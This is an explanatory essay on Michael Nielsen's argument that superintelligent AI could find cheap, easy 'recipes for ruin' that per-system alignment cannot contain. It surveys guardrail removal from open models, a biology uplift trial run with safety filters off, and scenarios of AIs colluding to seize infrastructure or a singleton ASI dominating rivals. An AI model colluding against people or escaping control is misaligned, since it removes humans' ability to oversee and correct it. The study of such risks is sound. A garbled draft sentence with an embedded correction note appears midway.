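# Michael Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" argument about artificial superintelligence

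## What does Nielsen argue, and where did the argument come from?

"Recipe for ruin" is Michael Nielsen's term for a technology so simple, cheap and hard to govern that a few people could use it to end humanity, or at least to do world-changing damage. Nobody has yet found such a technology, and it may not exist. Nielsen introduced the phrase in September 2023, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He fears that very capable AI will discover such recipes, and that making each AI system well behaved will not stop people from getting them. His argument does not depend on machines escaping human control, which is the concern of most writing on catastrophic risk from AI.

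Nielsen is an Australian-American physicist who wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing with Isaac Chuang. Between 2011 and 2015 he wrote a free online book about neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In *Which Future?* (2026), he recounts taking part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declining any further involvement. He now works at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster."

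### The steps of the argument

Nielsen uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. He excludes tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. In the September 2023 essay, he expected ASI within three decades, perhaps much sooner, barring a disaster or a major effort to slow its development.

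The argument starts from science in general. Nielsen holds in that essay that human understanding is always dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial and destructive ends. Relativity and quantum mechanics underlie much of modern medicine, materials and computing, but they also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have learned only the parts with good uses. *Which Future?* adds the rough reason that someone who learns to turn a dial one way to improve an outcome can often turn it the other way to worsen it. In a footnote, Nielsen concedes that nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern, since a chain reaction is a sudden change in kind. He falls back on the broader idea that deep understanding comes before all its uses, and that whether the good uses outweigh the bad ones in our universe is a question of fact that logic can't settle.

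ASI would multiply understanding, even if it were an obedient tool with no aims of its own. Software is easy to copy, so anyone who could make one artificial version of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could make a great many. Some of them would work for people the rest of us would not want to have that help.

Much faster science may turn up recipes for ruin. Nielsen treats whether such recipes exist as a separate question from AI, and imagines putting it to an all-knowing oracle. His definition has changed a little over time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (December 2023), a recipe for ruin need only cause "catastrophic world-changing damage"; in *ASI existential risk* (2025), it must end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it.

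Nielsen does not expect AI systems' refusals to be enough to keep people from getting recipes for ruin. Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its developers or users intend and refuse what they judge unsafe. It produces guardrails, meaning trained refusals and filters. A well-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the highly rated ones. Nielsen grants that this has given ChatGPT and Claude somewhat stable guardrails. But guardrails would have to hold on every ASI that anyone ever builds, and he thinks people will remove them or leave them out.

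Finally, Nielsen argues that alignment work speeds up progress toward superintelligence, because customers, investors and governments want AI that behaves well. In 2023 he called the choice between doing this work and abstaining from it the "alignment dilemma", and said he was "genuinely torn" about it.

A reader can reject this last claim and still accept the rest of the argument. If alignment work has no effect on the pace of AI, the same danger would still arrive, but somewhat later.

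### Four hopes

In the September 2023 essay, Nielsen also states the argument in reverse, as four hopes, any one of which would be enough to avert this danger. Perhaps no recipes for ruin exist. If they do, perhaps ASI won't be able to develop them. If it can, guardrails may be tight enough that people in practice never learn them. If people do learn them, perhaps nobody will have both the wish and the means to use one. Nielsen has "strong doubts" about all four. He also calls recipes for ruin "just one lens on the problem", so averting this danger would not avert every danger from ASI.

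The danger arises only if all four hopes fail, so its probability is the product of four chances. The figures here are invented to show how those chances combine. The chance that recipes exist is 0.5. If they exist, the chance that ASI finds one is 0.5. If it does, the chance that guardrails fail to keep the recipe from people is 0.8. If they fail, the chance that someone uses the recipe is 0.5.

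0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

Each factor is a probability conditional on the earlier hopes having failed, so multiplying the four doesn't assume that they are independent. Four fairly gloomy guesses give a result of one in ten. A sceptic needs only one strong reason to reach a much lower figure, since reducing the first factor to 0.01 brings the result down to 0.002. Someone who puts all four at 0.9 gets about 0.66. People who argue about the total can therefore disagree mainly about one factor.

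This arithmetic leaves out time and the harm done by living with the threat alone. Guardrails must keep working from year to year, and on everyone's systems rather than one company's, so the third figure gradually rises as systems multiply. Even in his optimistic scenario, Nielsen expects that if mass destruction became as easy as buying a gun at Walmart, it would lead to surveillance and authoritarian rule on the scale of Stalin's or worse.

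Nielsen himself gives no such numbers. He believes the risk is significant and has no strong view of its size, and he thinks that "probability of doom", the figure AI researchers like to ask each other for, is a badly misleading concept. Outcomes depend on choices. He had grown tired of hearing people at AI companies quote the number fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no bearing on it, and he judged its main use to be marketing. (The 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody that appears in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the note with which he replaced his book in November 2026, is a figure he attributes to people at the AI labs.)

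The complaint is fair against a single number with no conditions attached, but weaker against an estimate that assumes a stated policy, such as the risk if nobody slows down. Nielsen himself makes a conditional estimate when he puts ASI between a few years and a few decades away, assuming no major change of attitude among technologists, no restrictive policies and no great war.

### Why he wrote it as an interview

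Nielsen doubted that his essay would change anyone's mind. When physicists encountered time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in relativity, the evidence settled the matter quickly. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster), he saw experts split into opposing camps and hardly anyone change their mind about the main question. At first he blamed poor work, but he later decided that the subject itself makes persuasion difficult, for three reasons that he calls persuasion paradoxes.

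The most direct way to show that a danger is real is to describe in detail how it could happen, but publishing a method that works would create the danger. Nielsen compares this to arguing to your boss that you should be fired, a case it is better to make badly on purpose. An AI investor had complained to him that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things go bad. Nielsen sympathised, but thought the vagueness was worth preserving. For this reason, he later cut a section on particular viruses from the published text of the talk behind *Which Future?*, even though all of it was public knowledge.

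A stronger argument that a catastrophe will happen also makes people more likely to prevent it. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that a nuclear bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build one.

The remaining paradox is specific to superintelligence. Any path to catastrophe that humans can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. The paths that would require it are hidden behind what the novelist Vernor Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall is not completely opaque, because an ASI would still have to obey the laws of physics.

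I don't want to give these equal weight would be one way to put it; more exactly, the middle paradox is the weakest.

[Correction: delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, a garbled draft line. The text continues here.]

The second paradox is the weakest of the three. It explains why a good warning may look mistaken afterwards, but it doesn't make the warning hard to construct. In climate science, which Nielsen cites, researchers built a strong argument and people acted on it. The other two paradoxes do make a warning hard to construct, and Nielsen points out that they also make it harder to argue against the risk. The lack of a concrete scenario would normally be reassuring, but here it offers little reassurance because careful people have a reason to withhold one. As a result, outsiders can't check the claim, since its supporters have good reason never to give details.

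After struggling to write a conventional essay, Nielsen wrote an imaginary interview, an idealised version of conversations he'd had with many people, because he thought an essay or paper would imply more confidence than the subject allows.

### Bostrom's hypothesis and Nielsen's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual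 or small group, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few actors would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require the technology to be cheap or easy. Ease is central to only one of his four types of vulnerability, which he calls "easy nukes". His other examples include a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, and a profitable process with ruinous side effects for the whole world. Nielsen's claim is narrower and involves more extreme harm. If someone finds a recipe for ruin, Bostrom's hypothesis more or less follows, given his assumption that some people would use it. But his hypothesis could also be true without a recipe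 for ruin, so evidence about arms races or pollution can support it without supporting Nielsen's claim.

Nielsen sometimes blurs this distinction. His April 2025 essay and *Which Future?* both apply Bostrom's label to the cheap-and-easy version, but he separates the two in a June 2025 postscript. There he also admits that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, so a rogue ASI isn't strictly a recipe for ruin, though he expects the cost to fall.

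Nielsen came to the idea mostly on his own. The September 2023 essay mentions Bostrom's paper only in passing. In the December notes, Nielsen says he had done most of the earlier work before reading the paper, and he calls his failure to engage with it an error.

### The later essays

In those December 2023 notes, Nielsen named the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even without stronger governance. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life. He also floated "provably beneficial surveillance", monitoring with strong guarantees for liberty, as a response to the danger. In April 2025 he examined alignment as a goal. He treated loss of control, in which an ASI pursues its own ends and humans can no longer stop it, as one case of a wider problem. He described alignment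 work as largely market-supplied safety, the kind that companies provide because customers, investors or governments reward it. In the June postscript, he told readers who thought he opposed aligning ASI at all that alignment is a subsidiary goal, as arm strength is for a swimmer. In *Which Future?*, published in February 2026, he contrasted technical alignment with external alignment, which means making the world outside the AI safe through defences, institutions and monitoring. He also replaced the yes-or-no hypothesis with the questions of how vulnerable the world is and whether better institutions can make it less so.

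Nielsen grew more confident over these years. In December 2023 he took Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. By April 2025 he suspected it was likely true, though he admitted that neither he nor a sceptical acquaintance could prove their instincts. By February 2026 he thought it "very likely" that ASI would find recipes for ruin.

Nielsen took his neural-network book offline on 27 November 2026, as Winer (2026) reported in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*. In the note that replaced it, he writes that he doesn't wish to help train people for work at the frontier labs. He also gives a new illustration of his argument. Suppose ASI speeds up technology a hundredfold while social defences keep their old pace. All the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the ozone hole, would then arrive in 1901, an equally hard set would arrive in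 1902, and so on. This shifts the argument's emphasis from how easy it is to cause a catastrophe to how quickly problems arrive. A recipe for ruin is dangerous whenever someone finds it, whereas humanity has so far survived each of the problems on Nielsen's list, with decades to work on them.

When excerpts from Nielsen's September 2023 essay appeared on the effective altruism movement's online forum, one commenter objected that an ASI could direct vast numbers of robots to run experiments and so would not need to rely on existing data. The April 2025 essay led to a Twitter exchange with Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, who argued that alignment really is the goal if a single ASI ends up dominant. After the November 2026 note, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News passed 300 comments within a day, by Winer's count. In *On Existential Risk,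 and Michael Nielsen's Future*, the blogger nescio13 (2026) agreed with most of the note but disputed its contrast between market-supplied safety and the alternative, arguing that the market supplies much of this safety only because laws and institutions assign the costs of harm to those who can prevent it.

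## Could cheap, easy ways to destroy the world exist, and could a superintelligence find them?

In the September 2023 essay, Nielsen asks his all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 could use to build a device that destroys the world, in a month and without arousing suspicion. If there isn't, he asks for the lowest price at which the teenager could do it.

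The oracle thought experiment separates the question of whether a recipe for ruin exists from the question of whether an ASI could discover it. Writers on superintelligence often credit it with godlike powers, and sceptics reasonably answer that no AI will have them. That objection doesn't apply to the oracle, which knows everything by definition. Only people who find it plausible that a recipe exists need to consider the second question.

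In the December 2023 notes, Nielsen argues that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on accidents of history as well as on the laws of physics and existing technology. He calls his earlier view, which left out history, too simple. For example, a germ that devastates one population may do little to another that already has some immunity. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that the order of invention matters, such as whether anyone builds an effective missile shield before or after many countries deploy long-range missiles. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would qualify, though he finds that implausible. He takes "grey goo" more seriously, his loose term for tiny self-copying things that remake the whole world.

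### Does great destruction need great inputs?

One objection is that wrecking a planet must take more energy than any teenager could afford. In the December 2023 notes, Nielsen checks this by looking at what the energy in nuclear weapons would cost. A kilotonne, the energy in a thousand tonnes of TNT, is about 4.2 trillion joules. A kilowatt hour of electricity is 3.6 million joules and costs roughly 5 cents wholesale.

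4.184 trillion ÷ 3.6 million ≈ 1.16 million kilowatt hours

1.16 million × $0.05 ≈ $58,000

Nielsen estimates that a kilotonne of energy, bought as electricity, costs "on the order of $50,000". At this price, the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotonnes, would cost less than $900,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. He uses a Brookings Institution estimate to calculate that one American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne, including development and testing, which is less than the price of the electricity. Nuclear weapons are therefore expensive because it is hard to get the scarce material and learn how to use it, not because of the energy they release, which was already in atomic nuclei.

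By the same calculation, the teenager's $10,000 buys 200,000 kilowatt hours, or about a sixth of a kilotonne, which could wreck a neighbourhood but not a planet. So the objection still holds in a narrower form, because no cheap recipe can include the energy needed to destroy the world. It would have to start a process that spreads by itself and draws its energy from what is already in the environment.

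In each of Nielsen's examples, a small cause has a vastly larger effect. Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is an imaginary form of water that stays solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself. A single crystal in the sea would freeze every ocean. Vonnegut got the idea from the chemist Irving Langmuir, through his own brother Bernard. Both scientists worked on cloud seeding, a real process in which small particles set off a much larger change. Ice-9 makes the idea of a tiny cause with a planetary effect easier to grasp, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence that such a thing is possible.

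The oxygen catastrophe, which did happen, is the best evidence in the essays that something small can transform a whole planet. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the atmosphere held only traces of oxygen, some cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases it. They got their energy from sunlight and copied themselves. The oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction. However, the process was far too slow for anyone to use as a weapon, and life adapted.

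Nielsen suggests in the September 2023 essay that fire might be a recipe for ruin if the air held much more oxygen, since anyone could then start firestorms like those that burned Tokyo and Dresden. He thinks it is mostly luck that we don't live on such a planet.

In the December notes, Nielsen imagines a less lucky planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium metal, each grain protected by a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with its oxygen. Once somebody learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, a single fire could spread across the sands and destroy everything in its path. Until then, the danger would have seemed absurd. Nielsen admits in a footnote that he made only a few basic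 sanity checks, not detailed calculations. He also doesn't explain how a planet would come to have so much magnesium metal, which on Earth almost always occurs in compounds.

These examples show that the energy objection is not a proof, but none of them shows that a recipe for ruin exists on Earth.

### Wouldn't it have happened already?

Some people dismiss Ice-9 on the grounds that water molecules in the oceans have been jostling into all sorts of arrangements for billions of years. If any arrangement could seed Ice-9, one would have formed by now, and the seas would be solid.

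In the September 2023 essay, Nielsen agrees that this argument makes Ice-9 unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years, but he thinks it is little evidence about whether somebody could design it. He explains in the December notes that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so billions of years of random motion have tried only a minute fraction of them. Someone with a deep understanding of water wouldn't search at random. Similarly, no atomic bomb formed by chance in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, but physicists exploded one less than seven years after chemists discovered fission.

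This reply protects only some recipes from the objection. If a trigger occurs constantly in nature, we can be fairly confident that it doesn't cause anything terrible. The objection may well rule out the magnesium planet, since lightning or a meteorite would probably have ignited the sand long before intelligent life evolved. It doesn't rule out something too intricate to arise by accident but easy for a person with instructions to make.

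Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence against the existence of such recipes than it seems. As Nielsen notes about fire, we probably wouldn't be here if enormous firestorms were common.

### The case for a friendly world

In the December 2023 notes, Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the Friendly World Hypothesis as obvious and never argue for it. But there is a good argument for it. A recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy, spread across the planet by itself, spread too fast for any defence to stop it, and have gone unnoticed until now. Most spreading processes stop, as fires do when they run out of fuel and epidemics do when they run out of people without immunity.

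Using dangerous knowledge has also tended to require a scarce ingredient. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. At least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Nielsen suggests in the April 2025 essay that this may be because fissile material is still hard to get.

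Scientists can also sometimes rule out a catastrophe in advance. In 1946, physicists calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not.

Finally, people respond to danger. In April 2025, Nielsen said the best sceptical reply to his own argument was that threats first appear as smaller problems and institutions adapt, as they did with the treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. He reckons that for every lasting failure, such as leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. The response to mirror bacteria, one of his own candidates for a recipe, partly supports the sceptics. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Some scientists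 who had been working towards them published a warning and publicly abandoned the work before anyone had made one.

Nielsen answers that institutions need time and that experts can miss what is coming. *Which Future?* opens with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. These cases are reasons to doubt both confident reassurance and confident alarm, because they show only that experts' intuitions about unknown physics are unreliable.

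Nielsen says much the same about his own side. He has put the oracle's questions to many people, and their answers tend to follow their training. Physicists and chemists have studied many astonishing properties of matter, so they suspect there are more to find. Economists have little intuition for this, just as physicists often have a poor intuition for scarcity. Some people decline to answer, including the programmer John Carmack, whom Nielsen considers too honest to be dodging the question.

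Physicists, however, train on a biased sample of marvels. They study the ones that turned out to be real, such as superconductivity and the chain reaction, and few of the imagined ones that turned out to be impossible. Their training is therefore a good reason to expect surprises, but a much weaker reason to expect a recipe for ruin. In December 2023, Nielsen called the matter an open question and said only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the world is not vulnerable. The physical evidence supports little more than that. His later essays add examples but no recipe, so his growing confidence rests mainly on judgement.

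### What could an ASI find by thinking?

In the September 2023 essay, Nielsen describes three barriers that could keep an ASI from discovering a recipe for ruin, even if one exists. The same barriers could prevent other discoveries too.

The intellectual barrier is that some ideas may be too hard even for an ASI to find. The answers to many problems, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check but very difficult to find. The resource barrier is that cleverness doesn't always replace equipment. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build a huge, expensive particle accelerator.

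Nielsen is most interested in the experimental barrier. Even with a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power, you couldn't do much medicine, because the human body depends on contingent facts, which could have turned out otherwise, such as the course of evolution, who your parents are and where you grew up. You might work out from theory that DNA is possible, but you would have to look to learn that people are made with it. The same holds for climate, psychology and astrophysics.

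Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, though. Nielsen once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun alone suggested that enormous explosions were possible, since nobody could explain what powered it.

Nielsen expects ASI to excel where an accurate theory already exists, because the theory already contains the relevant facts. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. Its inventors needed no new observation of nature, because the possibility was already implicit in existing ideas about computation. He expects many more discoveries of this kind. But the consequences of a correct theory can be hard to derive. Physicists know the basic equation that governs water molecules, but as far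 as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived the ordinary laws of flowing water from it.

Nielsen's answer to the chance objection also makes it harder to argue that an ASI would find such a recipe. If there are so many possible designs that nature has tried only a tiny fraction of them, an ASI can't try them all either. Nielsen accepts in *Which Future?* that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long anyone looks. A recipe for ruin could therefore exist and never be found. Whether an ASI would find one depends largely on how well AI can direct a search, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about that.

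Mathematics is the simplest test, since it needs no laboratory. Peter Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that by September 2026 AI had solved a number of open problems, and AI companies were using proofs to show what their models could do. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a system can produce huge numbers of candidate solutions and score each one with almost no effort, and that such methods have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. The intellectual barrier has fallen a long way in mathematics.

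Cryptography comes closer to Nielsen's fear. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which the internet relies, while their researchers were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". Cryptographers trust a system because it survives repeated attempts to break it, so people had deliberately searched for such flaws and missed these before the two companies found them within months. This makes it less reassuring that nobody has found a recipe for ruin, especially as hardly anyone has been looking for one.

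Neither the proofs nor the cryptographic weaknesses are a recipe for ruin. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. A defence was ready before the attack, because the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt, rest on different mathematics and don't share the flaws. Switching to them takes work, and both companies have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much the models contributed or how difficult an attack would be.

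Outside such exact fields, the evidence for the intellectual barrier is stronger. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist), though people propose them more freely. The models did worst in fields where theories compete and context matters. But the raters favoured ideas that were probable and resembled their own over novel ones, so they may have underrated unfamiliar ideas that would work, as Leahy did with the atomic bomb.

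### How much do experiments slow it down?

Scientists who already use AI offer some evidence about the practical barriers. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 of them, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent reported a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. Most of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output. Hall cautions that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

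This pattern is what one would expect from Nielsen's experimental barrier, with ideas accumulating faster than laboratories can test them. Science may still have sped up, and few scientists expect its pace to stay the same. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98 per cent of their survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is not very surprising, and help with reading and writing made up over half of the average respondent's requests.

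A randomised trial gives firmer evidence on a different point, whether AI can get an untrained person through difficult laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

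Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

The result is less reassuring than the headline figures. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. The models tested are also now well over a year old. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which someone acting alone would have had to find.

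The trial shows that in mid-2025, good advice was a poor substitute for practical experience. A procedure that 94 per cent of people fail to complete isn't a recipe for ruin, but the trial doesn't test whether a future AI could invent an easier procedure.

In the 2024 essay, Nielsen predicts that ASI will remove many of today's practical bottlenecks, for instance with robots that gather data far faster than people can, but that new ones will then appear. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that the experiments robots can handle are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

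But only the discoverer bears those costs. A government or a rich company might spend ten years and billions of dollars on experiments to find a procedure that, once written down, others could follow for $10,000.

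## Would aligning each AI system keep the danger contained?

Suppose an AI company built an ASI that never helped anyone find a recipe for ruin, however cleverly they asked. Nielsen argues in the September 2023 essay that this wouldn't contain the danger, because the same would have to be true "for all ASI systems, ever".

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding that is. If 100 ASI systems each had a 1 per cent chance of letting a recipe out, and they failed independently of one another, the chance that none of them would do so would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

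1 − 0.37 = 0.63

If 100 AI systems are each 99 per cent reliable and fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, each system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

In practice, systems would tend to fail together, because developers copy one another's methods and train on much the same data. If the 100 systems formed ten groups of ten, and the systems in each group either all failed or all held, the chance of at least one failure would drop to about 10 per cent. If all 100 shared every weakness, the chance would be 1 per cent, but then they would all fail at once. For a recipe for ruin that may still be safer, since a single leak could be enough even if the other 99 systems held.

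The arithmetic holds only if every developer is trying to keep recipes from getting out. A system built without guardrails has a failure rate close to 100 per cent, and one such system is enough to let recipes out, however reliable the others are. Most of Nielsen's reasons for pessimism concern people who would build or want a system like that.

In his September 2023 essay, Nielsen imagines that a firm builds the first ASIs and that they are perfectly safe. Other people then use the firm's ideas to build less safe ones, either because they are incompetent or because they mean something different by "safe". Vladimir Putin, for instance, would probably choose very different guardrails. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need a scarce material, AI consists mostly of ideas, and the computing it needs gets cheaper. GPT-3 took a large team and budget to build, but within a few years small open-source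 groups were getting better results for modest sums.

Guardrails are also far easier to remove than to build. In the April 2025 essay, Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who removed them from an openly available model for a few hundred dollars. More elaborate safety schemes don't reassure him. In 2023 he compared them to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns deadly if the cook gets any one of them slightly wrong.

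His most general reason, from the April 2025 essay, is that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal with an objective test, whereas "safe" depends on what people currently agree is safe. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe, and Nielsen doubts that armies or many open-source groups would accept an AI that withholds some truths. He concludes that an unrestricted system will always be easier to build than an aligned one.

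This argument is more convincing about borderline cases than about the extreme one. People disagree over whether an AI should explain how to pick a lock, but almost nobody thinks it should explain how to kill everyone. Developers could in principle share that one rule while disagreeing about everything else. They would still have to recognise a recipe for ruin without having seen one before, and trust their rivals to apply the rule too.

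### Holding a model back in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a small test of containment. In April, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. They were to use it to secure their own software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months, which is useful when they can spend the time repairing software, but it bound only Anthropic. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the leading ones by some months, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If a company withholds a model for longer than that gap, it mainly deprives its own customers. A company also cannot keep a discovery secret for long if others are close behind. Anthropic and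 OpenAI, for example, separately found the same kind of weakness in internet cryptography.

None of this involved a recipe for ruin. A delay would help much less against one, because two months is long enough to patch a program, but there is no defense against what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe.

Nielsen's view of open models has shifted. In September 2023, he wrote that they might spread power more fairly in the short term but would make things worse in the long term, when the problem is humans having too much power. In a footnote to the June 2025 postscript, he "somewhat reluctantly" favoured open models at the frontier, because outsiders can test them much more thoroughly than a company's private models. The 2026 gap makes the choice difficult, because releasing a model openly lets outsiders find its flaws but also makes it impossible to recall.

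### Power or control?

Nielsen argues in the April 2025 essay that the power an ASI confers matters more than who or what wields it. His reason, given in a footnote to the 2023 essay, is that if a hostile ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use the same capability, or something like it, to do enormous damage.

Nielsen doesn't think loss of control is unlikely, and his April 2025 essay answers several common reassurances about it. He disputes the claim that nobody will build AI agents with aims of their own, because such agents are profitable. He also doubts that people will refuse to hand machines real power, since the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system for launching its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. He questions whether we could switch off a harmful system by asking whether we could switch off Facebook,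 now that so many people and interests depend on it. He complains that readers who find rogue machines far-fetched go on to dismiss the whole danger.

A reader who discussed the essay online partly agreed, writing that whether ASI threatens humanity may not depend on whether people can control it, but the best way to avert the threat does. In the reader's view, companies and countries should coordinate ASI's development if people can control it. Otherwise, the options are to pause development, try to make ASI benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside it.

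The reader is right. Nielsen wrote that control is not fundamental to whether ASI poses an existential risk "or how to avert it", and the last phrase is too strong. An agreement that lets a few governments run ASIs under inspection makes sense only if those governments can control them.

Another reader pointed out that AIs could end humanity without any special technology, by gradually taking over ordinary robots and the infrastructure that people depend on, then colluding to cut off basic needs. The reader expected Nielsen to answer that the AI itself is the world-destroying technology, and thought that this would stretch the idea. It would, because running a planet's infrastructure is neither cheap nor simple. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen describes ASI as "a kind of recipe for ruin" but also calls loss of control a special case of "too much concentrated destructive power". Only the second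 description fits the robot scenario. The difference matters because technical alignment directly addresses the danger of AIs colluding against us, but only partly addresses the danger of a cheap procedure that any human could follow.

### One ASI to stop all the others

The strongest argument for relying on alignment is that the first ASI, or the organisation that owns it, could become a singleton, an agent powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising. The leading developer would use its ASI to lengthen its lead, and then to find and stop every other project. Only one system would have to be safe, rather than every ASI ever built, so the 63 per cent in the example above would fall to 1 per cent. The same ASI could look out for recipes for ruin and intercept anyone who tried to use one. Safety would then depend entirely on whether that ASI did what people wanted.

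Steve Byrnes told Nielsen on Twitter that if a singleton arises, whether that is good or bad, alignment is the goal after all, despite the title of Nielsen's essay. Nielsen quotes this in the June 2025 postscript and paraphrases it more strongly, as the claim that if we're headed towards a singleton then we surely need to focus on alignment. Byrnes's own sentence is conditional and doesn't predict or welcome a singleton. He also wrote, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, that he would still be pessimistic about AI takeover even if there were an easy technical way to control AI.

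Chris Leong, commenting on Nielsen's April 2025 essay, was more hopeful. He argued that defences built by human institutions can only delay the danger, but that an aligned ASI, if possible, could do better than any institution and so provide a stable long-term solution.

Nielsen replies to Byrnes in the postscript that alignment is still only a subsidiary goal that companies will pay for anyway. He adds that the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer in time but also made one less likely, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

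That doesn't answer Byrnes, because if a singleton does arise, its alignment decides nearly everything, no matter how many people companies already pay to work on alignment. Nielsen gives a better answer earlier in the postscript, where he says that aligned ASI won't prevent conflict with other people's ASIs unless one organisation "rises to totalitarian dominance". On this view, the plan works only through an outcome most people would consider a disaster. It is also unclear whether anyone could get far enough ahead. In 2026 the leading companies were close together, although an ASI might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

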